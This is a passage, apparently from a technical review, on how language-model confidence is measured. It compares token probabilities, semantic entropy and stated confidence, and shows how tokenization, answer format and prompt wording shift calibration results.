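That example is convincing, but the accuracies are less so. Holtzman and colleagues took the equal accuracy of all three scores on the reversed items as support. But the scores can only disagree when the scored strings differ, and each reversed item scores the same string for every answer. If competition had been lowering the accuracy of the plain answer probability, that accuracy should have risen on the reversed items. It rose for four of the eight model sizes, stayed the same for one and fell for three, including the largest (from 85.2% to 83.6%). The less natural phrasing of the reversed items may have hidden some of the benefit.

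Whatever explains its success, the corrected score can help a system choose an answer but can't be the target for a stated confidence. The score is a ratio that can exceed 1 (it could be 200, for example), so it isn't a probability, and converting such ratios into probabilities would require summing over every possible string.

### How much competition there can be

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, pointed out that nobody had measured the competition itself. They define its amount as

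$$\text{SFC} = \sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}} \bigl(P(\mathcal{G}_\ell \mid x) - P(\ell \mid x)\bigr),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the list of answer options and $\mathcal{G}_\ell$ is the set of all strings that mean the same as option $\ell$. If the options in the opening example are "the United States" and "Canada", the amount is (0.68 − 0.28) + (0.32 − 0.32) = 0.40.

For real models nobody can list every synonym. But synonyms can't take more probability than the options leave over, so the competition is at most one minus the options' total probability. It follows that competition cannot change which option comes out on top when

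$$1 - \sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}} P(\ell \mid x) < P(\hat{y} \mid x) - P(y_2 \mid x),$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the most probable option and $y_2$ the runner-up. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35. The remaining 0.10 is smaller than the gap of 0.20, and even if all of it belonged to synonyms of "puddle", that option would only reach 0.45. In the country example, the remaining 0.40 is much larger than the gap of 0.04, and competition does change the result.

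Wiegreffe and colleagues gave six models up to eight solved examples and checked this condition on OpenBookQA, CommonsenseQA and MMLU, a large set of exam questions from 57 subjects. For the largest GPT-3 base model (one trained only to predict text), with eight examples from MMLU, the condition held for 98% of questions when the prompt listed lettered options and the model had to answer with a letter. It held for 67% when the model had to write out one of the listed options, and for under 5% when the prompt contained only the question. Nobody can therefore rule out competition for most questions asked without options, as ordinary questions are. Failing the condition doesn't prove that competition changed an answer, though, because the leftover probability may belong to irrelevant strings.

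Reducing competition among wordings didn't reliably make the models more accurate. For two of the weaker models, accuracy on MMLU tended to fall as the options' total probability rose (a rank correlation of −0.84), while for the two strongest models the correlation was positive and almost perfect. The correction proposed by Holtzman and colleagues always helped when the models hadn't seen the options. It generally hurt the two strongest models, which were most accurate when they had seen the options.

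On MMLU, showing the answer options without the question raised their total probability from 0 to 67% on average. Adding the question raised the total by only about 3 points, but it raised accuracy by about 12. So the total mostly reflects whether a model knows which strings are acceptable, while its knowledge of the subject affects how it divides that total among the options. An answer's probability depends on both, so it can be low when a model knows the fact but not the expected wording.

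This reply is a serious objection to the claim that competition explains why models get questions wrong. It is a weaker objection to the arithmetic at the start, because accuracy depends only on which option has the highest probability, while a comparison with stated confidence depends on how high that probability is. If the leftover 0.10 in the bath example belonged to synonyms of "whirlpool bath", competition wouldn't change the prediction, but the meaning's probability would be 0.65 rather than 0.55.

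### One string, several tokenizations

Even a single string can have several sequences of tokens behind it. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, use a small vocabulary with the tokens "a", "ab", "b", "c", "ca" and "cab". The string "cab" can then be one token, or "c" and "ab", or "ca" and "b", or three single letters. The product formula for answer probability covers only one of these splits, normally the tokenizer's default. The probability of a string $s$ is really a sum over all of its splits $t$:

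$$P(s \mid x) = \sum_{t \to s} P(t \mid x).$$

Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proved in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* that computing this sum exactly is intractable in general (#P-hard). The number of splits grows exponentially with the text's length, and the paper's short abstract can be split in more than $10^{267}$ ways. Researchers therefore estimate the sum from a sample of splits.

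The effect is usually tiny. Chirkova and colleagues measured it for two small models on texts ranging from Wikipedia articles to computer code. Including the other splits typically improved the log probability by less than 0.5%, and by 2% at most. A 2% improvement in log probability would raise an answer's probability from 0.25 to about 0.257, which is negligible compared with the rise from 0.28 to 0.68 in the country example.

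Rare words can be exceptions. Geh and colleagues found that for "Hypnopaturist", which looks like a made-up word, the default split had only 0.0004 of the word's total probability, while another split had 0.9948. Scoring only the default split would understate the word's probability by a factor of about 2,500. This error mainly affects researchers who feed a text back into a model to score it, because the tokens a model generates itself are nearly always the likelier split.

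A more ordinary choice, how to tokenize the space before an answer letter, matters more. In many multiple-choice tests, the prompt ends with "Answer:" and the evaluator reads the probabilities of the letters A to D. The space can be part of the letter's token, or it can end the prompt and leave the letter as its own token. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compares these two conventions, both common in published work, on 15 open models. For the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 base model, joining the space to the letter cut the expected calibration error on MMLU from 7.4% to 1.7%. Most models improved, but Llama 3.1 70B Instruct became slightly less well calibrated and lost first place in accuracy to Qwen 2.5 72B. The Qwen model's accuracy on HellaSwag rose by over 11%.

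These shifts are probably consistent with the tiny effect that Chirkova and colleagues measured. Splitting the text into a lone space and a lone letter is unusual, so that split adds very little to a sum in which every split is weighted by its probability. But a prompt that ends with a space forces the model into that split every time. *Mind the Gap* includes a check on whether the split is responsible. When the options had numbers instead of letters, the two conventions gave identical results for Llama 3.1 8B, because its tokenizer always separates a space from a digit.

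Spaces also affect where a word or an answer ends. In most vocabularies the space comes at the front of a token, so the probability of "mat" doesn't include the probability that the word ends there. *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (Oh and Schuler, 2024) compares "I was a mat in France" with "I was a matron in France". If "matron" consists of the tokens "mat" and "ron", it can never be more probable than "mat", although it makes far more sense. Suppose "mat" has a probability of 0.020 and "ron" follows it with a probability of 0.95. "Matron" then has a probability of 0.019, and the finished word "mat" has at most 0.001. Adding 0.020 and 0.019 would count the 0.019 twice, which is how the probabilities of all words can add up to more than one.

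Their correction moves the space to the end of the word:

$$P'(w) = P(w) \cdot \frac{P(\text{a new word starts after } w)}{P(\text{a new word starts at } w)}.$$

Oh and Schuler studied how well models predict human reading times, but the same mistake is possible with answers. The probability of "Washington" includes the probability of "Washington Irving" unless the researcher also scores the end of the answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues use a bound that holds only if no option is the beginning of another, and they found up to 24 exceptions among 1,140 MMLU questions.

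### Long answers and easy tokens

An answer whose two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 has an answer probability of 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. Its length-normalized probability is the geometric mean,

$$\left(\prod_{t=1}^{L} p_t\right)^{1/L} = \sqrt{0.36} = 0.60.$$

The product of an answer's token probabilities is the chance that the model will produce exactly that string when sampling at temperature 1. This product nearly always shrinks as the answer gets longer. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a product of 0.35, even though each token was very likely given the ones before it.

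The geometric mean gives those ten tokens a score of 0.9, which describes how predictable a typical token was but isn't the probability of any event. If four rival two-token answers each had a product of 0.25, their geometric means would be 0.5 each and add up to 2, while the probabilities of rival answers can't add up to more than 1. A longer answer can also score higher than a short one. If the answer with token probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 continued for two more tokens with probability 1, its product would still be 0.36, but its geometric mean would rise from 0.60 to 0.77. A stated confidence of 77% would then match the longer version but look too high for the shorter one.

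Length normalization often helps a system choose between options, as it does for the largest GPT-3 on HellaSwag, but the plain product of token probabilities did better on ARC Easy. Holtzman and colleagues suggest two reasons why normalization can help. Models may assign a little probability to irrelevant tokens at every step, which unfairly penalizes long answers. Or length may indicate how rare a string is, so dividing by it works a little like their own correction. Neither explanation implies that the normalized score is a degree of belief.

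Tokens also differ in how informative they are about an answer. In the earlier "Canberra" example, the model was nearly certain of "berra" once it had written "Can", which shows only that it could finish the word. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu et al., 2026) found the same pattern in five reasoning models (models that write out their working before answering) on hard mathematics and science questions. It used four measures of certainty, each describing how strongly a model favours its top candidates for the next token. By all four, the later pieces of a word had higher average certainty than the first. Digits, mathematical symbols, punctuation and formatting also had higher certainty than tokens made of ordinary words.

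The average token probability of a response therefore depends partly on what kind of text it contains. Suppose ordinary words average 0.70 and everything else averages 0.95. A response in which 20% of the tokens are digits, symbols and formatting would average 0.75, and one with 60% would average 0.85, even if the model was equally sure of both conclusions. Zhou and colleagues tried leaving out the later pieces of words and numbers, but this didn't consistently make the scores better at predicting correctness, so the easy tokens evidently aren't pure noise.

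Their averages were also better at identifying the questions a model tends to get right than at picking out the correct response among several to the same question. On the second task, the scores for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B were close to chance. Such a score may indicate how hard a question is but give very little information about the particular answer that a stated confidence refers to.

### Semantic entropy

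The obvious repair is to add up the probabilities of answers that mean the same thing. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, turned this into a practical method with three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, which a second language model or a specialized classifier decides.
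3. Add up the probabilities in each group and compute the entropy over the groups.

With $P(m \mid x)$ as the probability of a group, semantic entropy is

$$SE(x) = -\sum_m P(m \mid x) \log_2 P(m \mid x).$$

In the country example, the entropy is 2.13 bits over the five strings but only 0.90 bits over the two meanings, which have probabilities of 0.68 and 0.32. The difference of 1.23 bits is uncertainty about what to call the United States.

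Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested whether semantic entropy predicts wrong answers in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They sampled ten answers per question and averaged the results over 30 combinations of models and question sets. Semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over strings and 0.698 for a version of P(True). Semantic entropy differs from entropy over strings mainly in grouping answers by meaning, so the gain is good evidence that variation in phrasing had been obscuring a useful signal. A simpler version, which uses the share of samples in each group instead of token probabilities, did about as well.

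When answers are grouped by meaning, the result depends on what counts as the same meaning. Farquhar and colleagues asked a Llama 2 model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so their method put the answers in different groups and treated the model as uncertain. Of the three samples they print, one gives the year and two give the full date, so grouping assigns a third of the samples to "1998", although all three imply that the launch was in 1998. Measuring the model's confidence in the year requires counting every answer that entails it.

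Sampling can also miss less likely meanings. A meaning with a probability of 5% has about a 60% chance of not appearing in ten samples. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) proposes estimators that use samples chosen for their different meanings, and criticizes the original method for lacking a proper theoretical basis. Longer texts may also differ in what they mention. One biography may mention a person's family and another their profession, even when the model is not uncertain about either. Farquhar and colleagues dealt with this by breaking each biography into claims, writing questions that the claims would answer, and sampling new answers to those questions.

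Semantic entropy is also conditional on the prompt $x$, so changing the prompt can change the entropy. It cannot detect errors that a model makes consistently. A model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it in all ten samples, which gives a semantic entropy of zero. This is a flaw if semantic entropy is used to estimate correctness, but not necessarily if it is used to measure the model's own uncertainty.

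Entropy also describes the whole set of answers rather than any one of them. In the country example it is 0.90 bits whether the model ends up saying "USA" or "Canada". To check a stated confidence, a researcher would need the probability of the relevant group, 0.68 or 0.32. This is a fairer comparison than the probability of a single string, but it is still the probability that the model gives an answer, not that the answer is correct. Adding up the wordings doesn't solve this problem in the lottery example, where a sensible model can nearly always name Claire while giving her only a one-in-four chance of winning. Grouping also doesn't guarantee calibration, which may depend on how the model was trained.

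### Calibrating the grouped probabilities

Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, treats grouped probabilities as measurements that need calibrating and accepts that they aren't yet degrees of belief. In his illustration, a model assessing a patient gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15. After a rewording that leaves the information unchanged, the probabilities are 0.20 and 0.40. The more likely phrase has changed, but the probability of some urgent response is 0.60 both times.

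Dixon estimates the probability that the patient's case is urgent by converting the 0.60 rather than using it directly. The researcher first decides which states matter and which phrases express each one, then uses cases with known reference probabilities to learn how the grouped numbers relate to those probabilities. The conversion might change 0.60 to 0.51. The researcher then tests it on new cases, including reworded ones.

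He tried this with two language models, on text compiled from Federal Reserve economic data and on simulations in which the correct probabilities were known exactly. The converted probabilities were more accurate than the percentages the models wrote out. They stayed largely stable when he paraphrased the prompts and changed, as they should, when he altered the evidence.

The method works only where someone can list the possible states in advance and has a reference to calibrate against, which rules out most open-ended questions. After calibration, 0.51 becomes an estimate of how likely the case is to be urgent given the evidence, and Dixon explicitly doesn't claim access to a model's "true belief". The conversion's success shows that token probabilities carry information about the world, but not that the model should have reported the unconverted numbers. The order in which the prompt presented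 the evidence still affected the converted probabilities.

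## Experiments that change the question, the answer format or the preceding text

If token probability is stable, it should stay roughly the same when researchers change something that has no bearing on whether the answer is true. For example, "What is George Rankin's occupation?" and "What does George Rankin do for a living?" ask for the same fact, and telling a model to keep its answer short gives it no new information about him. New evidence therefore couldn't explain a large change in probability in either case.

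### Rewording the question

In *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024) compared five ways of estimating a model's confidence in a fact. They used eight open models from the Falcon and Mistral families, all several generations old by now:

- a probe trained on the model's activations;
- sequence probability, the average log probability of a text's tokens;
- stated confidence on a scale from 1 to 10;
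- the probability of "Yes" when the model is asked whether a statement is true, a close relative of P(True);
- consistency, the agreement among ten sampled answers.

They tested the first four on true and false statements. They made the false ones by swapping in another item of the same type, such as China for France as Victor Hugo's birthplace. They also tested all five on predicting whether the model would answer a question correctly. Sequence probability there was the probability of the question's own tokens, so the study never measures the probability of a model's answer.

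A Mixtral model wrote ten rewordings of each statement or question, and a separate classifier kept those that entailed the original and were entailed by it, leaving about eight per item. Most sound natural, but a few do not ("In which city did Louis Renault first see the light of day?"). The researchers then made ten versions of each test set, with one randomly chosen rewording per item, and measured how well each estimator ranked true above false or known above unknown. Their metric was the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which, like AUROC, depends only on ranking. AUPRC varied by 5 to 10 percentage points across the versions, and the researchers concluded that every estimator was robust to paraphrase.

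This result supports token probability less than it seems to. Sequence probability ranked statements above chance but about 0.3 below the probe on average, and a mediocre ranking can easily be equally mediocre for every wording. A ranking measure can also stay the same when individual scores change a lot. For example, AUPRC would not change if a rewording raised one true statement from 0.5 to 0.9 and lowered another from 0.9 to 0.5.

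Mahaut and colleagues examined individual facts only with the probe. Its score barely changed across wordings for many facts, but for others the standard deviation reached 0.5, and in a very few cases 0.7. For a score between 0 and 1, a standard deviation of 0.5 roughly means that half the wordings scored near 0 and half near 1. They interpret this as evidence that the models store some facts in a way that depends on wording. The variation may also be partly due to the probe, since they trained it on the original wordings only. Their results don't show how much the token probability of an individual claim changes with wording.

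They also translated the statements into French and Polish. In the larger models, the scores for the translations correlated with the English scores at 0.77 to 0.92. For the smaller Falcon chat model, the correlations were 0.67 for French and only 0.35 for Polish, a language its developers hadn't claimed it handled well.

### Rewording the instruction

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, leave the question alone and reword the instruction that comes with it. Their ten instructions include "Answer the question as short as possible" and "Provide an answer with minimal words for the question". They tested nine models on four sets of factual questions, and computed the length-normalized probability of the same answer after each instruction. (OpenAI doesn't provide the probabilities needed to do this for GPT-4o, so they used whatever answer it gave each time.) If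 $c_{ij}$ is the confidence in answer $i$ after instruction $j$, their robustness score over $N$ answers is

$$1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{Std}_j(c_{ij}).$$

A confidence that never changes scores 1, and random numbers score 0.728. These are the averages over the nine models:

| Measure of confidence | What the researchers reworded | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | The instruction to answer | 0.916 |
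| P(True) | The instruction to answer | 0.939 |
| Stated confidence | The instruction to answer | 0.968 |
| Stated confidence | The request for a confidence level | 0.904 |

The 0.916 for token probability means an average standard deviation of about 0.08, so an answer with a typical probability of 0.70 would often fall between 0.62 and 0.78. The standard deviation varied widely between models and was about 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.18 for Mistral's 123-billion-parameter model.

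Stated confidence was steadier than token probability under the same rewordings. Xia and colleagues' explanation is that the model mostly gives the same answer whichever instruction it gets, and they always use the same words to ask for its confidence, so very little has changed when it states its confidence. When they reworded that request, stated confidence was slightly less stable than token probability.

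Steady confidence isn't necessarily informative, since a model that always said "90%" would score a perfect 1. The paper therefore also measures sensitivity, which is how much more confidence differs between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. Token probability scored 0.194 and P(True) 0.229, while stated confidence scored 0.065, below the 0.091 that random numbers scored. Stated confidence is steady partly because it depends little on which answer is being judged, so token probability's higher sensitivity is a real advantage.

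All ten instructions ask for a short answer. Xia and colleagues deliberately kept them similar to avoid changing the question's meaning, but this similarity also makes their test less demanding.

### Option letters and written answers

Reading a model's choice from the probabilities of the option letters assumes that its reply would begin with the chosen letter. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two ways this assumption fails. The reply may begin with other words, as in "I believe the answer is A", or with a letter that isn't the model's choice, as in "A possible answer could be C", where "A" is an article. The paper's remedy is prefilling, in which the researcher writes the opening words of the reply so that the letter comes next.

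*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the option letter with the highest first-token probability to the option the model chose in its written reply, as identified by a trained classifier. On MMLU, the two differed on 9.0% of questions for Mixtral and 51.4% for the smallest Llama 2, the lowest and highest rates among the six models tested. On survey questions about public issues, the rate for the smallest Llama 2 was 66.2%, largely because it often refused to give an opinion. All six were Llama 2 or Mistral chat models, so these rates are not a guide to current systems.

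Comparing first-token probability with stated confidence is meaningless when the most probable first token doesn't match the answer the model writes. Suppose "A" has a first-token probability of 0.55, but the model writes that the answer is C and that it is 80% sure. The two figures are about different answers, so the 25-point gap between them is not evidence of whether the model is honest.

Instructing the models to start with a single letter reduced the mismatch on the survey questions for five of the six models, but giving an example of the format often made it worse. The example contained only placeholders such as "Option 1" and ended with "Answer: C". With this example, the largest Llama 2 had "C" as its most probable first letter about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under the strict instruction. Its written answers were spread more evenly, so the letter in the example had changed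 the token probabilities much more than it changed the written answers.

Wang and colleagues also shuffled the options ten times and measured the entropy of the model's choices, which is zero if it always picks the same option. Under the loosest instruction, the smallest Llama 2 had an entropy of 1.19 by first token and 0.41 by written answer. Written answers were at least as consistent as first-token choices for five of the six models. They were less consistent for Mixtral, with an entropy of 0.68 against 0.52 for first tokens. Llama refused about half of the questions, so some of its consistency may come from repeated refusals.

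*Look at the Text* (2024) argues that reading option probabilities made sense for older models, which followed instructions too poorly for their replies to be interpreted, but makes less sense for models that can simply answer. Larger models also had fewer mismatches between the most probable letter and the written answer, so the problem may be much smaller today. But researchers who use letter probabilities still have to check for mismatches.

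### The same answer after different prompts

Kim and Kang ran the most informative test of stability, because they changed only the text before the answer. They used five open chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four question sets (TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and part of MMLU), giving 20 settings of 734 to 1,155 questions each. Each model first answered every question under the prompt that asks for a best guess and its probability. Kim and Kang then kept the answer, the stated confidence and the verdict on the answer's correctness fixed.

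They then measured the answer's length-normalized probability in three scoring contexts. In the bare context, the model sees the question followed by "Answer:", and its reply consists of the answer. The next context differs only in that "Answer:" stands at the start of the reply. The generating context is the prompt that had actually produced the answer, with the reply beginning "Guess:". Averaged over the 20 settings, the results were:

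| Score | Mean | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token, bare context | 0.149 | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token, "Answer:" moved into the reply | 0.185 | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| Token, generating context | 0.732 | 0.308 | 0.757 |
| Stated confidence | – | 0.433 | 0.702 |

The same answers to the same questions were almost five times as probable in the generating context as in the bare one. If a model stated 75% confidence in an answer with these average scores, it would be almost perfectly faithful measured against the answer's probability in the generating context, but overconfident by 60 points measured against its probability in the bare one.

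AUROC also rose in all 20 settings, so the context changed the ranking of the answers and not only the scale of their scores. In the bare context, token probability distinguished right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance and clearly worse than stated confidence did, but in the generating context it did better than stated confidence.

The average calibration errors are almost identical, 0.309 and 0.308, but the bare scores were lower than accuracy in 18 of the 20 settings, while the scores from the generating context were higher than accuracy in all 20. High scores are closer to accuracy when a model answers most questions correctly. The generating context gave the better-calibrated token scores in eight of the ten settings where accuracy was above 50%, and in none where it was below 50%.

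Kim and Kang define the gap between the two kinds of confidence as

$$g = M(\text{stated}) - M(\text{token}),$$

where $M$ is ECE or AUROC. In an invented example, stated confidence has an ECE of 0.30 and token probability has 0.40 in the bare context and 0.15 in the generating context. The gap goes from −0.10 to +0.15. That is a shift of 0.25, and it changes which signal looks better calibrated. Across the real settings, the average size of the shift was 0.287 for ECE, against an average bare-context gap of 0.304. For AUROC the shift was 0.189 and the gap 0.145. The better signal clearly changed in eight settings under each measure, and in five more under AUROC if one ignores statistical uncertainty.

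Recalibration doesn't remove the difference between contexts. Kim and Kang fitted the best conversion from score to accuracy separately in each context, and the generating context still gave more accurate confidences (a Brier score of 0.170, against 0.196). In every setting, a conversion fitted in one context and applied in the other did worse than one fitted in the context where it was used.

The shift was at least as large in four bigger models of up to 72 billion parameters (0.306 to 0.359 for ECE). In base models it was about half as large, and AUROC rose in only nine of 20 settings. But the comparison with base models is rough, because they often didn't answer in the requested format, and only 12% of the questions remained for one of them.

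### Which words in the prompt matter

The bare and generating contexts differ in several ways, so Kim and Kang also built the prompt up in stages. With "Guess:" at the start of the reply each time, the scores were:

| Prompt | Mean token score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.229 | 0.611 |
| Instruction to give only a short guess | 0.582 | 0.719 |
| Generating prompt without its request for a probability | 0.663 | 0.759 |
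| Full generating prompt | 0.732 | 0.757 |

Most of the change comes from telling the model to give only a short answer. Asking for a probability raised the scores by another 0.07 but barely changed their ranking. The effect of each edit depends on the order of the edits, so Kim and Kang don't assign each one a fixed share of the change.

This is probably because a chat model given only a question tends to reply in a full sentence. It may be certain that the answer is Canberra and still give "Canberra" a low probability as the first word, because a reply would more usually begin with "The capital of Australia is". An instruction to keep the answer short makes such openings much less likely. Kim and Kang don't test this explanation, but it fits their finding that the instruction matters a lot while moving "Answer:" hardly matters. It would also explain the poor ranking in the bare context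 if some answers are less usual than others as complete replies.

Another of their experiments suggests that the scores in the generating context are somewhat inflated. They had each model answer every question again under the short-answer instruction, and the wording differed in about 60% of cases. They then scored both answers in both contexts. The original answer scored 0.318 higher than the new one in the generating context, but 0.121 lower under the short-answer instruction. Because the models always chose the most probable token, an answer tends to score high in the context that produced it. In the bare context, which produced neither answer, the two scored almost the same.

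Part of that 0.732 therefore reflects how the answer was selected. Some of the pairs probably contain the same answer in different words, and the preference within those pairs has nothing to do with the facts.

### Grading, formulas and multiple choice

Kim and Kang varied several other choices that a researcher has to make. This table has the average change in the gap between stated and token confidence:

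| Change | Where they read the token score | ECE gap | AUROC gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare context to generating context | – | 0.287 | 0.189 |
| Lenient to exact grading | Bare | 0.181 | 0.033 |
| Lenient to exact grading | Generating | 0.005 | 0.027 |
| Geometric mean to first token only | Bare | 0.054 | 0.070 |
| Geometric mean to first token only | Generating | 0.060 | 0.026 |

Switching to a different way of computing calibration error moved the gap by at most 0.027 on average.

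Stricter grading can make token probability look better than stated confidence even when the model's behavior is unchanged. Suppose stated confidence averages 0.85, the bare token score is 0.15, and stricter grading lowers accuracy from 0.50 to 0.40. Stated confidence goes from 0.35 too high to 0.45 too high, while the token score goes from 0.35 too low to 0.25 too low. Both were equally far from accuracy before the change, but the token score is now closer by 0.20. In the generating context, a token score of 0.73 would also be too high, so stricter grading would increase both errors by 0.10 and the gap between them would stay at 0.12.

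Three contexts and two formulas give six reasonable ways to compare the same answers. In 17 of the 20 settings under AUROC, and in nine under ECE, the choice among them changed which signal was better.

Results were more stable with multiple choice. When the models chose a letter from the options in SciQ and MMLU, the ECE shift was at most 0.057 for four of the five models. The exception was Qwen3.5-9B, which shifted by 0.343 on SciQ and 0.148 on MMLU. The signal with the better AUROC never changed. This is somewhat reassuring for studies that read confidence from option letters, as Kumar and colleagues did. But even the bare version of this test told the model to reply with only one letter, so the stability may come from the instruction as much as from the format.

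### Stated confidence also depends on wording

None of this makes stated confidence more reliable than token probability. Kim and Kang also wrote an answer into the model's reply and let the model add only the probability, using questions from TriviaQA, which lists several accepted names for each answer. The model gave the main name 0.152 more confidence than the first alternative on the list where the two differed, although both were correct.

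The main correct answer received only 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong one taken from another model's mistakes on the same question. In 46% of pairs the two answers received the same confidence, and in 22% the wrong answer received more. On questions a model had got wrong, it gave its own wrong answer about as much confidence as the right one. Models gave lower confidence to obvious nonsense, such as the answer to a different question, which averaged 0.183.

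Kim and Kang's reporting checklist covers both kinds of confidence. They ask researchers to report:

- the prompt and decoding method that produced the answer, and whether the score and the grade both refer to that answer;
- the full text before the answer when they read its probability, including the chat template, and where the answer starts;
- how they combined the token probabilities, and how they graded the answers;
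- a ranking measure as well as ECE, with the details of the ECE calculation and an interval for the difference between the two signals;
- the source and exact wording of any answer they supplied for the model to rate.

Published work doesn't always state the full scoring context. Kim and Kang examined 15 methods from 12 earlier comparisons and found a full statement for 11 of the methods. Six of those 11 used a prompt that didn't ask for confidence, and five used one that did. Kim and Kang chose the studies for this purpose, so the counts show that practice varies, but not how common each practice is.

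### Using the prompt that produced the answer

A defender of token probability can argue that some contexts are better than others for measuring it. The model never gave its answer in the bare context, so the 0.149 is the probability of something it didn't write there. Only the probability in the generating context played a part in producing the answer. If a stated confidence is supposed to describe that act of answering, the generating context is the natural place to measure the probability.

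The evidence partly supports this reply. Token probability was most informative in the generating context for both sets of answers. For the second set, which came from the short-answer instruction, its AUROC was 0.775 under that instruction, 0.730 under the prompt that asks for confidence and 0.573 in the bare context. So the advantage comes from using the prompt that produced the answer, not from a particular wording. Kim and Kang recommend the generating prompt when a model scores its own answer to decide whether to give it.

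The shift is also much smaller when both prompts tell the model to answer briefly. Changing from the short-answer instruction to the full generating prompt moved the gap by 0.113 for ECE and 0.050 for AUROC, and it never clearly changed which signal was better. Much of the 0.287 shift comes from including a context that is poorly suited to short answers.

I̶t is a good reply to the largest numbers, but it doesn't rescue the idea that each answer has one probability.

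The average score was 0.562 under the short-answer instruction (with "Answer:" before the answer) and 0.732 in the generating context. Both are sensible ways to ask a question, yet a model that stated 73% confidence would look honest by the second score and overconfident by 17 points by the first. Kim and Kang conclude that no context is neutral. The defender's rule selects one number for each answer, but that number describes how readily the model gave this answer to this prompt, and it is inflated because the answer was selected in that context.

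### The claim that token probability is less sensitive to prompts

Some researchers prefer token probability to stated confidence because they expect it to be more stable. Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, ask a model whether a claim is true. They add up the probabilities of the tokens that mean "true" and of those that mean "false", and call the difference between the totals internal certainty. With totals of 0.80 and 0.15, certainty is 0.65. They write that this measure is "less sensitive to prompt variation" than stated confidence because it relies directly on token probabilities.

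They report no experiment in which they reword the certainty prompt, and the reason they give isn't enough, because Kim and Kang's scores also rely directly on token probabilities and still changed fivefold. The formula could also make certainty less stable, because it sets certainty to 1 when the two most probable tokens both mean "true". For example, if "True" has a probability of 0.40, "true" 0.31 and "False" 0.29, certainty is 1. If a small change in the prompt swapped the last two values, certainty would drop to 0.69 − 0.31 = 0.38.

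Internal certainty was not clearly better calibrated than stated confidence either. Its ECE was lower in eight of the 15 combinations of model and test set and higher in seven. The paper's full method beat stated confidence in all 15, but it also uses a measure of how consistent the model's explanations are.

Xia and colleagues came closest to testing the claim directly by comparing stated confidence with P(True), which is also the probability of a verdict. When they reworded only the instruction to answer, stated confidence was steadier than P(True) (0.968 against 0.939). The claim remains a hypothesis. It could still be right for rewordings of the verdict question itself, and the multiple-choice results suggest that single-token answers are fairly stable once the expected format is clear.

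### A poor measure, or confidence that changes with context

If a model's token probabilities change with the prompt, they may be a poor measure of its confidence, or its confidence may have changed. A model's confidence about Australia's capital should change if the prompt adds new evidence, such as a document about the country's government. An instruction to be brief isn't evidence about capitals, so it wouldn't change a rational believer's confidence. But a model needn't be rational. It might be less sure of a fact under some wordings than others, and then an accurate measure of its confidence would change too.

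The jump from 0.149 to 0.732 seems to reflect a flaw in the measurement. The most plausible explanation is that the score in the bare context mixes doubt about the fact with doubt about how to phrase a reply, and the short-answer instruction removes most of the doubt about phrasing. The information that separates right answers from wrong ones was presumably in the model both times, since the weights and the question were the same, but the bare score hardly reflected it.

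With smaller changes, it is harder to tell whether the model's assessment of the fact changed or only its preferences about phrasing. Mahaut and colleagues' probe reads a model's activations rather than its choice of words, yet its scores also varied widely for some facts. If the probe is sound, wording affects something closer to the model's assessment of the fact. However, Xia and colleagues' rewordings changed stated confidence less than they changed token probability. This could be because the model's assessment stayed the same while its preferences about phrasing shifted, or because stated confidence is simply insensitive, as their other results suggest.

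Kim and Kang's design can't show whether the model's confidence changed with the prompt, because they held stated confidence fixed and scored only one string per answer. A better test would add up the probabilities of all the wordings of an answer in each context. Suppose the string "Canberra" had a probability of 0.15 in the bare context, but all the replies naming Canberra added up to 0.90. If the total stayed near 0.90 under other prompts, the model's confidence would have been stable and the single string would have been a poor measure of it. If the total also changed, and the model became more willing to abandon its answer, its confidence would probably have changed with the prompt. Token probability might then be a good measure of a state that doesn't last beyond the prompt, and stated confidence could be faithful only to the model's state when it answered.

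## The probability of an answer compared with the probability that it is true

At least two token probabilities from a single model could be taken as its confidence in an answer. The answer probability is how likely the model is to produce that answer. P(True), the probability the model gives to "True" when it sees the answer as a proposal, estimates how likely the answer is to be right. The two can differ widely even when nothing has gone wrong.

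Suppose someone asks a model what causes the tides, and it replies "the Moon's gravity" with an answer probability of 0.25. Most of the remaining 0.75 is spread over other acceptable wordings, such as "lunar gravity" and "the pull of the Moon". When a prompt presents "the Moon's gravity" as a proposed answer, the model gives "True" a probability of 0.90, so P(True) is 0.90. If the model also states a confidence of 90%, that statement is exactly faithful when measured against P(True) but overconfident by 65 points when measured against the answer probability.

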